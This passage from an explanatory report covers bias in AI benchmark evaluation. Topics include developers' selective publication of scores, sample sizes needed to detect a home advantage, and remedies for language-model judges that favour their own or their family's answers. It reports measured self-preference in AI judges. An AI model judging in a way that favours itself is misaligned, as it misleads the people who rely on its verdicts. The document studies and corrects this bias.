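Selective publication can also create a home effect where none exists. Suppose models' scores typically differ by 5 points from what their ability predicts, in either direction. If a developer publishes its own benchmarks only when its model beats the prediction, its published home scores will average about 4 points too high. The regression will estimate a home effect of about 4 points, even though every test was fair. If the developer also hides its poor scores on other people's benchmarks, its estimated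 ability will rise and the home effect will look smaller.

Lin and Lin tested how much selective reporting can distort a ranking. They took a nearly complete table of 30 older models' scores and deleted about three-quarters of the scores used to rank them. When the deletions were random, models moved an average of 3.7 places. When high scores were more likely to be kept, the average was 5 places or slightly more. A regression can't correct this distortion unless someone knows which scores are missing and why.

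*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes close to the test described here. It estimated models' abilities as 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading labs had published scores, or two to three months of progress at the study's rate of 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant. The study also counted a benchmark as a target if any one of eight labs had reported a score on it, so it measured whether labs do better on popular benchmarks, not whether each lab does better on the benchmarks it reported itself.

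### How many questions it takes

A small home advantage is hard to detect. The simplest test needs four scores, one for each of two models on each of two suites. Suppose every answer is right or wrong, about half are right, and each score comes from n separate questions. Each score then has a variance of 0.25 ÷ n. The double difference uses all four scores, so its variance is 1 ÷ n and its standard error is 1 ÷ √n.

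To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. Therefore

n = (2.8 ÷ effect)².

Detecting a double difference of 2 points takes (2.8 ÷ 0.02)² = 19,600 questions per score, or 78,400 across the four scores. Detecting 5 points takes about 3,100 questions per score, and detecting 10 points takes about 780. With only 60 questions from each model's own family, Chen and Liu could not rule out chance even for GPT-4.1's 10-point gap. If each developer gains 2 points on its own evaluations, the double difference is 4 points, which takes 4,900 questions per score to detect.

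Reusing questions lowers these numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. The saving is larger still when the experiment changes only the harness or the judge:

| Comparison | Variance × n | Questions needed to detect 2 points |
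|---|---|---|
| Two suites, different questions for each model | 1.00 | 19,600 |
| Two suites, same questions for both models | 0.50 | 9,800 |
| Two harnesses, same questions throughout | 0.26 | 5,100 |
| Two judges, same answers throughout | 0.20 | 3,900 |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results. The last row assumes that the judges disagree on 10% of answers. Their verdicts have zero difference on the other 90%, so each answer contributes a variance of only about 0.10, and there are two answers per question. The harness row uses Liu and Han's finding that a new harness changed the outcome of about 13% of hard coding tasks. At that rate, a single run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified could reliably detect only a harness advantage of at least 6.4 points.

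Running each question several times also helps by averaging out the randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference by more than 40%.

Related questions, by contrast, increase the number of questions a test needs. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that its standard error was about three times what it would be if the questions were treated as independent, so a test like this would need about nine times as many questions to reach the same precision as one with independent questions. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates sample sizes that allow for difficulty shared between models. It also adjusts for the number of comparisons, which matters in a crossed design because 20 comparisons at the 5% level would produce one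 false alarm on average if there were no real differences.

Adding questions to each suite can't make up for having too few suites. Suppose specialization gives the double difference a standard deviation of 5 points across pairs of suites. Showing that developers gain 2 points on average would then take (2.8 × 5 ÷ 2)² = 49 pairs, even if each suite had unlimited questions. Two companies that exchange tests can therefore learn about their own suites but not about developers in general.

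### What the remedies fix, and what they cost

Most of the tested remedies apply to the judge, and none covers every step:

| Remedy | Step it corrects | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal elicitation | Prompts and harness | Extra runs and engineers' time | Bias in the questions and judge |
| Outside reruns | Prompts and harness | A full run by another organization | Bias in the questions and usually the judge |
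| Judges from several companies | Judge | One more grading per judge | Biases that the judges share |
| Excluding related judges | Judge | A smaller panel | Biases that the other judges share |
| UDA | Judge | Several judges and a small trained network | Biases that most judges share |
| Comparing one quality at a time | Judge | Longer prompts and verdicts | Family preference and shared mistakes |
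| Rewording answers | Judge | One more model call per answer | Shared mistakes |
| Human spot checks | Judge and answer key | Human labor | People's own shared preferences |

Putting equal effort into eliciting each model's best performance has produced the largest measured correction. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, newer models' leads of 7 and 19 points shrank to half a point. A company comparing commercial products can rarely fine-tune its rivals' models, but it can try the same number of prompts on each model and report the median score.

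Outside reruns can reveal an exaggerated score, but according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, outside checks lag a release by weeks to months. A rerun with the same questions and judge also repeats any bias in them.

Adding judges from other companies dilutes each judge's self-preference, but it adds less information than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The labels from 100 people per item served as the standard. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

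votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r],

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

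The panel was about as accurate as its best member on one set of items (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on another (77.7% against 84.2%). The comparison is a little unfair to panels, since nobody knows which judge is best until people have labeled the items. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online stores, found that combining 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes but still beat every individual judge. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another version of one already on the panel.

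Neither study measured favoritism, and a panel may be better at reducing favoritism than at improving accuracy. If all nine judges misread a question in a way that affects every contestant equally, accuracy falls but the ranking doesn't change. If only one judge prefers its own answers, averaging the nine scores shrinks that bias to a ninth. Errors that the judges share with some contestants but not others are more dangerous, because they can change the ranking.

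Excluding related judges takes almost no effort and can change results. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, removing one family from a balanced panel of four changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of the outcomes, depending on the family. But if each model is scored by every judge except its own company's, different models will face different panels, and a model will gain if its excluded judge is strict. Using only judges from outside the contest avoids this problem. Otherwise, evaluators need to adjust the scores for each judge's leniency.

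UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, corrects the judges' verdicts instead of replacing the judges. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which an unexpected win raises a rating more than an expected one. A small neural network takes the two competing answers and the judge's own answer to the same question as input, and sets how much the verdict changes the ratings. Training pushes the ratings each judge produces toward the average across all judges.

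*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction with ten judges. Before the correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' ratings of them. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. The narrower range is weak evidence of accuracy, because UDA trains judges to agree. Better evidence is that the average correlation with human ratings on 100 new prompts rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA can reinforce a bias that most judges share and may make very good judges slightly less accurate. In addition, three of the ten judges were GLM models from Zhipu AI, the researchers' employer, so any preference for that family would have had three votes in the consensus.

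Yang and colleagues tried a simpler correction that changes only the prompt. The judge picks the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins most of the five comparisons wins overall. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges, without noticeably weakening their ability to recognize clearly better answers. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and averaged less than 20% for the other three. The researchers did not try the method on judges that underrate themselves, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not separate family preference from self-preference.

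Rewording has also had mixed results. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it weakened a judge's preference for its own student models in two tests but not in a third.

Comparing judges with one another can't reveal a bias that all of them share. That takes a standard from outside the panel, such as software that checks the answers or people who grade a random sample. With a sample, the correction is

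corrected lead = judge's lead on all answers − (judge's lead on the sample − people's lead on the sample).

If human graders put model A ahead by 3 points on the sample and the judge puts it ahead by 8, evaluators subtract the 5-point difference from A's lead on the full test. Human graders have shared tastes too. Chatbot Arena voters, for example, like bullet points and emojis, so the graders should be experts in the subject where possible.

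Precise spot checks are expensive. If the judge and the human graders disagree on 20% of answers, people would have to grade both models' answers to about 1,250 questions to detect 5 points of favoritism. Yang and colleagues estimate that having three people grade each of 2,000 answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500, while the two models they used as graders cost $77.81. At those human rates, the check would cost about $6,300 to $9,400, and specialists would charge more. Using a model judge alongside people saves some of the labor, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it judges.
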